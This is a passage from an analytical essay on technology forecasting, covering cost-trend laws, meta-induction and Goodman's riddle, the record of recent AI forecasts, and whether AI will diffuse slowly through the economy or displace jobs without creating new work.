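cost = *B*(production / *A*)^(−*m*/*g*),

which is Wright's law. For example, if cost falls by 10% a year and production doubles every three years, cost falls by 27% per doubling.

Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and concluded that their database had too few exceptions to separate Moore's law from Wright's law. So even a careful back-test on 62 technologies didn't solve Goodman's problem for these two rules, which would disagree if production suddenly sped up. The comparison also slightly favors Wright's law, because a real forecaster would have to predict production before using it to predict cost.

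*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction. Agreement between the two laws therefore gives a forecaster little extra reason for confidence.

### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how much to trust forecasts from Moore's law. Their model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so one that raises the cost this year also raises the expected cost in every later year.

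They estimated each trend from only the last five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, from *m* past changes, is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from errors in estimating the trend. With five past changes, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these figures, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With 33 past changes, the figure for twenty years falls from 100 to 32. Even an endless record couldn't reduce it below 20, because the future shocks would still be unpredictable.

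The errors grew at about the rate this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, and chose the amount that best matched the errors. This departs slightly from fixing everything in advance, but they adjusted only one number for all the technologies, so they had little room to fit chance patterns. However, many of the 6,391 forecasts overlap, so they are not separate tests.

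*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* forecast that the price of solar panels would keep falling by about 10% a year, but gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. A probability like this is much more useful than a single predicted price, because a buyer can compare the cost of waiting with the chance of being wrong.

### What the cost tests support

These results are good evidence that a technology's cost tends to keep falling if it has been falling for several years. A forecaster could reasonably apply them to the cost of having AI do a fixed task. The cost of "an answer from an AI model" is a poor measure, because an answer in 2026 may be far better than one in 2022. Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty with television sets, which improved greatly over the period.

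The tests provide much less support for the three claims about AI. They predict each technology's future from its own past, while the slow-diffusion claim predicts AI's future from the histories of other technologies. The tests also measure only cost. A technology can become cheap long before firms reorganize around it, and its price doesn't show whether it is safe or whether displaced workers will find new jobs.

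The choice of technologies also limits the results. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. This was sensible for a study of improving technologies, but it relied on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power wouldn't have had. Technologies that failed quickly may never have had enough data to be among the original 66. The tests therefore can't show how often a promising new technology will start to improve.

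Predicting which new technologies will succeed seems harder than extending a cost trend. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *Technology Review* had done poorly at predicting breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests watching for technologies that are already improving rapidly, as computer chips did for decades.

Experts have made large errors in both directions when forecasting costs. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, according to Farmer and Lafond. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 test of six energy technologies in which both experts and cost curves tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did. So a forecaster can't correct expert opinion by always adjusting it in the same direction.

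### How forecasts about AI have done

There is now a short record of forecasts about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI's progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

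| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |

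Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and was more optimistic than most of its members. He did not expect a score of 97% until 2030.

Forecasts about mathematics were off by even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

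Todd gives two main reasons for his errors, and both concern which pattern to project. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or the older, slower one would return. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the two. He also mistakenly expected test scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when a low score was more likely to grow by a fixed multiple.

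Suppose a model scores 5% on a test and its successor scores 10%. Someone who expects another five points each time will predict 15%, 20% and 25% for the next three models, while someone who expects the score to double will predict 20%, 40% and 80%. Both patterns fit the two known scores, though the doubling can't continue for long, since the score after 80% would be 160%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes, but a forecaster should be cautious about a measure that somebody chose after seeing which one worked.

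### Capability, revenue and social effects

Forecasts about AI's effects on society have a different record. Todd reports that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. People who underestimated what AI could do were therefore not necessarily wrong about how quickly it would change the economy.

Their success on the economy is weak evidence for the slow-diffusion claim, though. Someone who thinks AI will transform the economy in 2030 could also have predicted that little would change by 2026, so the result hardly changes the odds between the two views.

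Revenue shows that customers find AI useful enough to pay for it, which a test score doesn't show. But a firm can buy a lot of AI before becoming more productive, and high revenue is compatible with many new jobs or very few.

The dozen misses on capability are also weaker evidence than a dozen separate failures would be, because a single change, the faster trend after 2024, could have caused most of them. They show that forecasters reacted too slowly to this change, but not that forecasters will react too slowly to the next one.

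Even scoring a forecast can require a choice, such as how to average the results. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress and made many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as it described. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress would take about eighteen months. They averaged over categories of prediction to get this figure, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their main estimate to about 75%.

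The same scenario projected revenue growth that was too slow. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue that month at about $65 billion. *AI 2027* was therefore too fast on some questions and too slow on others, which a single overall score would hide.

### Following the methods that have worked

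A natural response to this record is to give more weight to the forecasters who did best. This is meta-induction, or relying on the methods of prediction that have worked so far. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used it to defend induction itself, using theorems from machine learning.

The idea developed from an argument Hans Reichenbach made in the 1930s, described in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* (Bakshi, 2025). Reichenbach thought nobody could show that induction will work, but that it is still the best bet. If the world is regular, induction will succeed, and if it isn't, no other method will either. Wesley Salmon objected that an oracle might predict an irregular world perfectly. Reichenbach replied that people who use induction would notice the oracle's success and start following it, but he didn't show how they could always do this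 without falling behind.

Schurz imagines a game in which several methods repeatedly predict a number between 0 and 1. After each round, everyone learns the true number, and each method receives a loss between 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for the worst possible one. The meta-inductivist sees the other methods' predictions and past losses before predicting.

The simplest strategy for a meta-inductivist is to copy whichever method has done best so far, but this can fail badly. Suppose there are two methods, exactly one is right in each round, and whichever is ahead is always wrong in the next round. If the meta-inductivist also happens to copy the wrong method whenever the two are tied, it will be wrong in every round, while each method is right half the time.

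Taking a weighted average avoids this problem. For example, each method can have a weight of e^(−*ηL*), where *L* is its total loss so far and *η* determines how quickly the weights respond. With *n* methods, *T* rounds and a suitable *η*, the meta-inductivist's average loss will exceed that of the best method by no more than

√(ln *n* / 2*T*).

This holds for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an enemy, as long as the loss from an average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. It does not depend on nature being uniform. The table shows the limit for ten methods.

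| Number of past cases | Greatest possible extra loss per case |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.024 |

The guarantee is strong for someone who forecasts the weather every day, but weak for someone with a short list of technologies. Suppose the outcomes are all 0 or 1, the loss is the distance from the truth, and the best of ten methods has an average loss of 0.2. After twelve cases, the meta-inductivist's average loss could be as high as 0.51. A person who always predicts 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.5 without learning anything. (The meta-inductivist will often do much better than the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.)

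The theorem also limits only the average loss across rounds. AI would be a single round in a game about technologies, so the meta-inductivist could be completely wrong about it and the guarantee would still hold. Following the best method doesn't help much either if all the methods are bad. If every forecaster on a panel expects a FrontierMath score below 40%, a weighted average of their forecasts will be below 40% too.

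### Does meta-induction favour ordinary induction?

The theorem supports following whatever has worked. To defend ordinary induction, Schurz adds that its methods have worked better than their rivals, so we should use them. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, separates these steps and questions whether the justification for meta-induction transfers to ordinary induction.

Bakshi grants the theorem but argues that the record can't single out ordinary induction. For any method that has done well, there are others that made the same predictions until now and will make different ones later. Bakshi calls these Goodman methods. For instance, one method might predict that every technology will spread slowly, while another predicts that every technology except AI will. Their records are identical, so the meta-inductivist must give them equal weight. If these are the only two methods, and "slow"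 counts as 0 and "fast" as 1, the meta-inductivist's forecast for AI is 0.5.

Schurz and Paul Thorn have proposed combining meta-induction with Norton's theory, using facts about a subject to identify the inductive methods that suit it. This might help, but Bakshi replies that the two approaches can disagree. Marie Curie had good facts to support her inference about radium chloride, but there was no long record of success that a meta-inductivist could have followed.

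This seems right, and it matters for AI. A meta-inductivist would at first have no reason to prefer a new method supported by good facts to a new method with no support. A method can also keep its high weight after the facts that made it work have changed. A method's track record and the facts supporting it are separate kinds of evidence, and a forecaster should check both.

### The riddle returns for methods

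Hetzroni argues that anyone who learns from successful methods faces a new version of Goodman's riddle. A method's past success doesn't show which description of it we should project. If several successful theories date from leap years, "build theories in a leap year" describes what the theorists did, but nobody would expect it to produce good theories in 2028.

That description is easy to reject, but Hetzroni also gives a real example from physics. Physicists built successful theories of forces other than gravity by requiring the laws to keep the same form when the description of a system changes in certain ways. In 1956, Ryoyu Utiyama applied this method to gravity and arrived at Einstein's general relativity. In 1961, Tom Kibble applied it with a larger set of changes and arrived at a slightly different theory, though the difference is currently too small to detect. Both physicists were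 following a method that had worked, but they understood it differently.

Hetzroni prefers descriptions that identify what contributed to a method's success, especially how the method used evidence. Resemblance in mathematical form is not enough. For example, physicists have had great success with differential equations, which describe continuous change, and biologists have borrowed them to study populations of predators and prey. The equations suit populations in which each moment's numbers affect the next moment's. For salmon whose generations never overlap, biologists instead use models that move forward one generation at a time. Someone who knew only that differential equations work couldn't have predicted this exception.

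This criterion depends on background knowledge, as Boyd's and Norton's do, so it won't always settle the matter. Hetzroni points out that it also raises a problem for Schurz. Before people can score a method, they have to decide which past predictions belong to it, and they can group the same predictions in many ways.

The cost tests show how much the grouping matters. Someone could describe the successful method as "extend the recent trend in the cost of a product that is already getting cheaper", which supports a forecast about the cost of AI chips. Someone else could describe it as "extend any trend that looks straight on a logarithmic scale" and use the same record to support a forecast about test scores, company revenue or the size of the whole economy. But Nagy and colleagues tested only costs, and their explanation for the regularity applied only where production was growing steadily.

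The recent forecasting success of AI company leaders can also be described in several ways. They may have done well because they see new models months before the public does. In that case, we should give extra weight to their forecasts of capabilities over the next year, but not to their forecasts of employment in 2035. They may instead have done well because they are optimistic about AI and optimistic forecasts happened to be right in this period, or because they understand technological change better than other people.

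We can test these descriptions because they lead to different predictions. If early access explains the leaders' success, they should do best on questions about models their companies have already built, and lose most of their advantage on questions about other firms' customers or about wages. If the leaders understand technological change better, they should keep their advantage on those questions too. Until someone makes that comparison, the leaders' record on capabilities gives little reason to trust their forecasts about jobs.

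## Worked judgement: will AI spread slowly and create new work?

The slow-diffusion claim is the easier of the two to judge, because its best-known defenders explain what they think causes the delay. The table shows the result of applying each step of the procedure to this claim.

| Step | Result for the slow-diffusion claim |
|---|---|
| State the pattern | After a general-purpose technology comes into commercial use, productivity across the economy takes decades to rise |
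| Write down a rival | It takes decades only if people have to do the reorganizing |
| Check the category's record in predictions | One clear success, with computers |
| Find the mechanism | Firms need complementary changes, and many need them for AI too |
| Find the warranting facts | Some hold for AI, mainly in regulated work, and others don't |
| Apply formal rules | No help, because the question is about a single possible exception |
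| Back-test | The delays have been getting shorter, so an average of past ones would have been too long |

### The argument in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor published this essay in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of and that will change society through the same slow process as earlier tools. They still expect the change to be more than minor. Their median outcome is that it will take "decades", though they don't treat this as certain.

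They separate four stages that forecasters often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods, such as a code editor with a model built in. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the longer process in which its use spreads and organizations adapt to it. A higher test score is progress only in invention. A model can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

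Narayanan's slides list what slows each stage of AI's development and adoption. Researchers tend to follow one another towards the same methods. Developers have to make a product reliable, which is harder than making it capable. Users need time to learn, dangerous uses need caution, and organizations, laws and norms have to change. Slow adoption also slows innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

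The essay's example of unreliability is a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection.

### What delayed electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a large motor. They kept the shaft, the belts and the multi-storey building, and gained little. Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email* that factories took decades to put a small motor on each machine, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the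 work.

The economist Paul David described this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. According to Buteau's summary of David in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, electricity drove less than 5% of factory machinery in 1899 and took about forty years to reach half. Reis's *We're in 1905* cites a later calculation by David and Gavin Wright that productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929.

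David's comparison proved useful. The economist Paul Krugman says studying electrification helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. This is a success for the category, but only one. Krugman also wants people to give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the computer boom, which ended disappointingly early. Nobody could have predicted that early end from the history of electricity.

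The delay has also shortened. Steam took nearly 50 years to affect American productivity statistics, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* Electricity took about 40, from the 1880s to the 1920s, and personal computers took a little under 20, from 1977 to the mid-1990s. In 1977, someone who averaged the first two delays would have predicted about 45 years for personal computers.

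The delays also had different causes. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a tiny part of the economy (reported in IMF 2025). That cause hardly applies to AI, because the white-collar industries where AI is most useful produce more than 40% of US GDP.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb kept raising productivity until everyone had one, the dynamo led to many further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. Those who claim that AI will spread slowly treat it as a dynamo. If AI is more like a microscope, the gains could start in a few thousand laboratories before most firms have reorganized, though firms would still have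 to put the discoveries to use.

### Which of the limits hold for AI?

The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor name may be warranting facts, so we can ask whether each one holds for AI in 2026.

Electricity was slow to reach farms partly because somebody had to build a line to each one, and that cause of delay clearly doesn't apply to AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that farm households waited more than 30 years for electricity after cities had it. People can use AI on devices they already own, by typing or speaking. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of an elite college, found that 80% of students were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The study suggests that adoption was fast partly because students didn't need to buy anything.

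Caution about safety still slows adoption, though the reported delay in hospitals is much shorter than "decades". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a medical system that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely. Regulators must approve it, hospitals must fit it into their routines, and doctors must learn to use it. Coding assistants, which face few of these obstacles, became widespread among software developers within one to four years.

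Many firms would also need to reorganize to use AI. The same report says that small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing equipment or money to bring it in. But electricity was delayed partly because owners had little reason to knock down sound factories, which could last for fifty years. To adopt AI, most offices would have to replace software, contracts and habits, which seldom last that long.

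Laws and norms may cause the longest delays. The report cites a forecast that self-driving vehicles will still be limited in 2030 because of public resistance, missing infrastructure and opposition from regulators. If several of these obstacles come one after another, the delays could add up to decades. Showing that they will would require evidence about how delays combine in each industry, which the history of factory motors can't provide.

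### How fast is AI spreading?

The answer depends heavily on what a forecaster counts. Most of the figures in this table come from surveys that *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares with similar surveys for earlier technologies. The figures in the last two rows are older and come from Narayanan's slides.

| Measure, in the United States | Figure |
|---|---|
| Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | 33% in mid-2024, 45% by the second quarter of 2026 |
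| Firms with employees that use AI for any purpose | 17% in November 2025, 24% in October 2026 |
| Workers for whom AI could affect at least half of their tasks | about 19% |
| Share of all work hours in which people use AI | 0.5–3.5% |
| Resulting rise in labour productivity | 0.125–0.875 percentage points |

These figures are compatible. Someone who asks AI to improve one email a week counts as a user, but spends hardly any working hours using it. The productivity figures are a quarter of the figures for hours, as if AI made each of those hours 25% more productive. The figure for tasks is an estimate of what AI could affect, so it doesn't measure how fast AI is spreading.

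Even if we only count users, the answer depends on the start date. Esposito and Zhang start from the first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2, a language model released in February 2019. But hardly any office workers used GPT-2, so one could also start from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The equivalent choice for personal computers is between the first mass-market machines in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981.

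| Share of workers using it for their job | From the first usable product | From the product that set the mass standard |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, 46% | 16 years | 12 years |
| Internet, 42% | 6 years | no separate date |
| Generative AI, 45% | 7 years | 3½ years |

AI has spread much faster than the personal computer, whether we count from GPT-2 or ChatGPT. Compared with the internet, it has spread slightly more slowly if we count from GPT-2 and much faster if we count from ChatGPT. So the same surveys can be used to claim that AI has spread no faster than the internet or that it has spread faster than any earlier technology.

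Firms have been slower than their workers to adopt AI, as they were with electricity and the personal computer. The share of firms using AI rose by seven percentage points in eleven months. Half of firms will use AI by about March 2030 if the share keeps rising by the same number of points, or by about September 2028 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Both dates are much too early to fit a forecast of "decades", but using AI for one purpose is a much smaller change for a firm than running half its machines on electricity was for a factory.

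The slow-diffusion claim is measured by productivity, and the evidence is mixed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar industries has kept growing since November 2022, while employment in them has fallen by 1.9%. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, argues that these industries have driven an economy-wide surge in productivity. If AI caused much of this surge, the claim already looks doubtful. But only 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, so AI can't explain much of the early surge.

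### Is AI adoption ordinary?

Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that people have adopted AI in a completely ordinary way. Vinsel, who studies technology and society, told a conference of historians in November 2026 that adoption is a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype leads people to experiment. A few early users show others what the tool can do, and those people try it and keep using it if it helps. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful, easy to use and cheap enough.

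Vinsel's description seems good, but it doesn't imply that adoption will be slow. If most people wait for a tool to be useful, easy and cheap, a tool that is free and works in plain English should spread quickly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI the fastest-diffusing technology in human history. That could be true even if all its users adopted it for ordinary reasons. So a forecaster can project the process Vinsel describes onto AI without projecting how long it took for earlier technologies.

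The speed also depends on who is adopting AI. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) writes that AI has had a negligible effect on everyday life, including family, food and transport, and that we are in the first five years of a 50-year process. But Lambert thinks AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity to knowledge work, which makes up about half of the American economy. A forecast that averaged the two would describe neither everyday life nor knowledge work well.

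*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, accepts that reliability and institutions slow diffusion, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to make AI's impact seem smaller. This is a fair warning to anyone who infers a small effect from slow diffusion, since electricity spread slowly and had an enormous effect.

### Could AI remove the obstacles itself?

In the table, the rival to the slow-diffusion claim is that the delay depends on people doing the reorganizing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how AI might remove that dependence. Very capable systems might adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. People who expect slow diffusion reply that the number of sign-ups is misleading, and that the right comparison is how deeply AI enters the economy.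 Those who favor the rival claim can accept that comparison and the whole history of electricity, because electric motors could not redesign factories. By Jackson's condition, we can project the decades of delay onto AI only if we have reason to think the delay would have occurred even if earlier technologies could have done the reorganizing.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more than once discussed the possibility that AI will begin to improve itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that their thesis would hold even then, because many of the limits on AI are external. For example, a system that rewrites its own software still can't give itself permission to treat patients.

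In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". Narayanan's example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

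The July statement is more useful to a forecaster because it includes a condition that could fail. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described the core of their thesis as "a very weak claim" that AI affects society when people deploy it, and that this gives people many chances to shape the effects. That would be just as true if deployment took three years. To conclude that it will take decades, they need the stronger idea that past technologies provide a road map for AI, which is how The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) presents their view.

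A self-improving system would probably affect some of the limits more than others. It could quickly become more reliable, and it might plan a firm's reorganization in an afternoon. It couldn't shorten a two-year trial of a cancer treatment by thinking faster, although a regulator might agree to accept other evidence. So recursive self-improvement would be a reason to stop projecting the delay onto a translation agency, but perhaps not onto a hospital.

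### Verdict on slow diffusion

Until about 2030, it seems reasonable for a forecaster to project some delay before AI raises productivity in organizations that must first change their rules, records or training. That date allows for the three to five extra years in medicine, and for the time it would take, at the present rate, for half of firms to start using AI.

The forecaster is not justified in projecting a delay of "decades" for the whole economy. That figure comes from cases in which people had to rebuild factories or wait for power lines, and the delay was already much shorter for computers. The forecaster is also not justified in projecting a slow start among individual users, because so many people have already started using AI.

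The forecaster should end the projection early if firms that simply buy AI begin to gain as much as firms that redesign their work around it, even if no one has announced a discontinuity. If most firms use AI for many of their working hours by 2030 and productivity still hasn't risen, the forecaster would have a reason to extend the projection.

### The record of new work

The job-replacement claim has a better past record, but it is harder to judge because one feature of that record may matter more than the rest.

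| Step | Result for the job-replacement claim |
|---|---|
| State the pattern | Twenty years after a labour-saving technology comes into wide use, as large a share of working-age adults have jobs as before |
| Write down a rival | This happens only while people can do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines |
| Check the category's record in predictions | Good, because people have predicted lasting mass unemployment since at least 1811 and have been wrong |
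| Find the mechanism | New products and lower costs create tasks, and employers hire people to do them |
| Find the warranting facts | Employers still need people for many tasks, but this may not last for twenty years |
| Apply formal rules | No clear answer, because which pattern is simpler depends on how much of the economy it has to explain |
| Back-test | Passes, but every test case had the same constant feature |

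Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) make a version of this claim in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey. They say the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers (with a range of 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. A forecast of net job growth could therefore be right even if millions of people have a very hard decade.

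The best-known evidence for new work comes from David Autor and co-authors, who compared successive lists of job titles from the US census. Esposito and Zhang report the Autor group's estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

This shows that the kinds of work people do can change greatly, but it doesn't show that new jobs made up for the lost ones. Suppose a town has 100 jobs, loses 60 of them, and gains 30 with new titles. About 43% of its 70 jobs are then new, but total employment has fallen by 30%. Better evidence that new jobs replaced the lost ones is that total employment kept growing. American payrolls gained about 37 million jobs between 1978 and 1998, while computers spread.

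Estimates also disagree about when the new work appeared. In Autor and co-authors' data, job titles from the previous decade accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000, which suggests that computers led to a burst of new work in the 1990s. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who used a different starting list for each decade, found a fall from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. Neither series alone is a sound basis for predicting how soon AI will create work.

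Esposito and Zhang also look at which firms created the jobs. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost about a million more than they added. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a new firm starts with no jobs to lose, whatever technology it uses, so it can only add them in its first year.

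Their comparison between industries is more relevant. By 1982, older firms had lost more jobs in industries more exposed to automation. By 1998, newer firms in those industries seemed to have made up part of the loss, but the uncertainty was larger than the estimate. So the computer era provides good evidence of early job losses in exposed industries, but only weak evidence that newer firms later offset some of them.

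The choice of period and measure matters here too. Lambert mentions Engels' pause, from 1790 to 1840, when British output per person grew rapidly but working-class wages stagnated. People had work during those fifty years, so the period counts as a success under the job-replacement claim, though a weaver's family might not have seen it that way.

### What employment studies have found so far

Studies of AI and employment seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure different things. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the overall job market 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records to rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI.

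The results are worse for young people. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks online work profiles, used a similar method and put the gap at 20% by August 2026, compared with 7% for workers of all ages. These are gaps between occupations, so they could partly reflect young people finding work in less exposed occupations.

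There are also signs of new work. Revelio found that the number of people in AI-related roles had grown by 19% since November 2022, compared with 3% for other roles. Two other studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found that people were starting 10% to 20% more firms in industries where AI was more useful. New firms may hire very few people, though, and official data through early 2026 show no extra jobs at new workplaces in industries more exposed to AI.

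AI could also affect pay before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. If that is right, a forecaster who counts only jobs will miss the main effect so far.

Esposito and Zhang's model helps explain why the overall figures are hard to interpret. In the model, AI makes computing 50% more efficient and also makes it easier to start new projects. If the whole efficiency gain arrives at once and existing products take time to expand, paid hours fall by 4.6%. If it arrives over seven years, which is closer to how AI has spread, hours never fall by more than 0.23% and recover in about the seventh year. Payroll data can't distinguish such a small fall from no effect, so the lack of visible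 job losses gives little reason to favour one over the other.

However, the recovery in the model can't settle the argument about new work, because the model assumes that every new product needs some hours of paid human maintenance and so creates jobs for people. A critic of the job-replacement claim doubts that assumption.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its earlier growth. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes RAISE US as a nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

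Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the white-collar decline mostly to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

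The difference between industries is some evidence that AI is involved, but the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this warning, since Levanon's group of white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, when few employers could have changed their hiring plans because of it.

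The number of missing jobs also depends on a projection. The figure of 1.5 million comes from extending the trend from 2005 to 2019 and subtracting the actual number of jobs. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon had earlier extended the 1.9% annual growth from 2015 to 2019 for a group of white-collar industries and found a gap twice as large. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs. Still, anyone who blames AI for a particular number of missing jobs is assuming that a particular past trend would have continued without it.

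Even if AI caused the whole gap, that wouldn't refute the claim that new work replaces lost jobs, because other work grew by much more. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) points out that large industries have often lost jobs while the overall market stayed healthy. This time, unusually, the losses are in industries that normally grow. Those industries took in many of the people who would once have worked on farms or in factories, so forecasters who expect new work should explain where it will come from instead.

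### The feature that every past case shares

The constant feature in the record on jobs is that people could still do many tasks that machines couldn't.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute about jobs comes down to this feature. The argument has three premises:

1. There are some number of jobs.
2. If AI does a job better than a person, AI will end up with that job.
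3. AI can do everything better than a person.

These premises imply that AI will do all the existing jobs. They also apply to any new jobs that AI leads to, so AI will do those too.

According to theahura, people who disagree have to reject the third premise, and their reasons are getting weaker. Companies can pay people to record almost any task and then train AI on the recordings. Some customers will always want things made by people, but theahura expects them to be a tiny part of the economy, like tourists who buy hand-carved souvenirs.

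The second premise seems weaker than suggested, because employers also care about cost. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $100 worth of drug research or $30 worth of bookkeeping, while a person can produce $20 worth of bookkeeping in an hour. If computing is scarce, its owner should use it for drug research and hire the person to keep the books, even though AI is better at bookkeeping.

That job may not pay enough to live on, though. If computing becomes so plentiful that anyone can buy another hour for $1, an employer can get $20 worth of bookkeeping from AI for about 67 cents, and has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. So scarce computing could protect jobs for a while, but less so as computing gets cheaper.

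Narayanan replies instead that being able to do a job's tasks isn't enough to take the job. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasts now show radiology growing for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be due to any known ability in which radiologists are better than AI.

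Radiology is a good counterexample to the second premise as theahura states it. But it is one heavily regulated profession, and what protects radiologists may not protect people who write advertisements or answer customers' emails. If hospitals keep radiologists because the law requires a doctor's signature, their jobs depend on that law.

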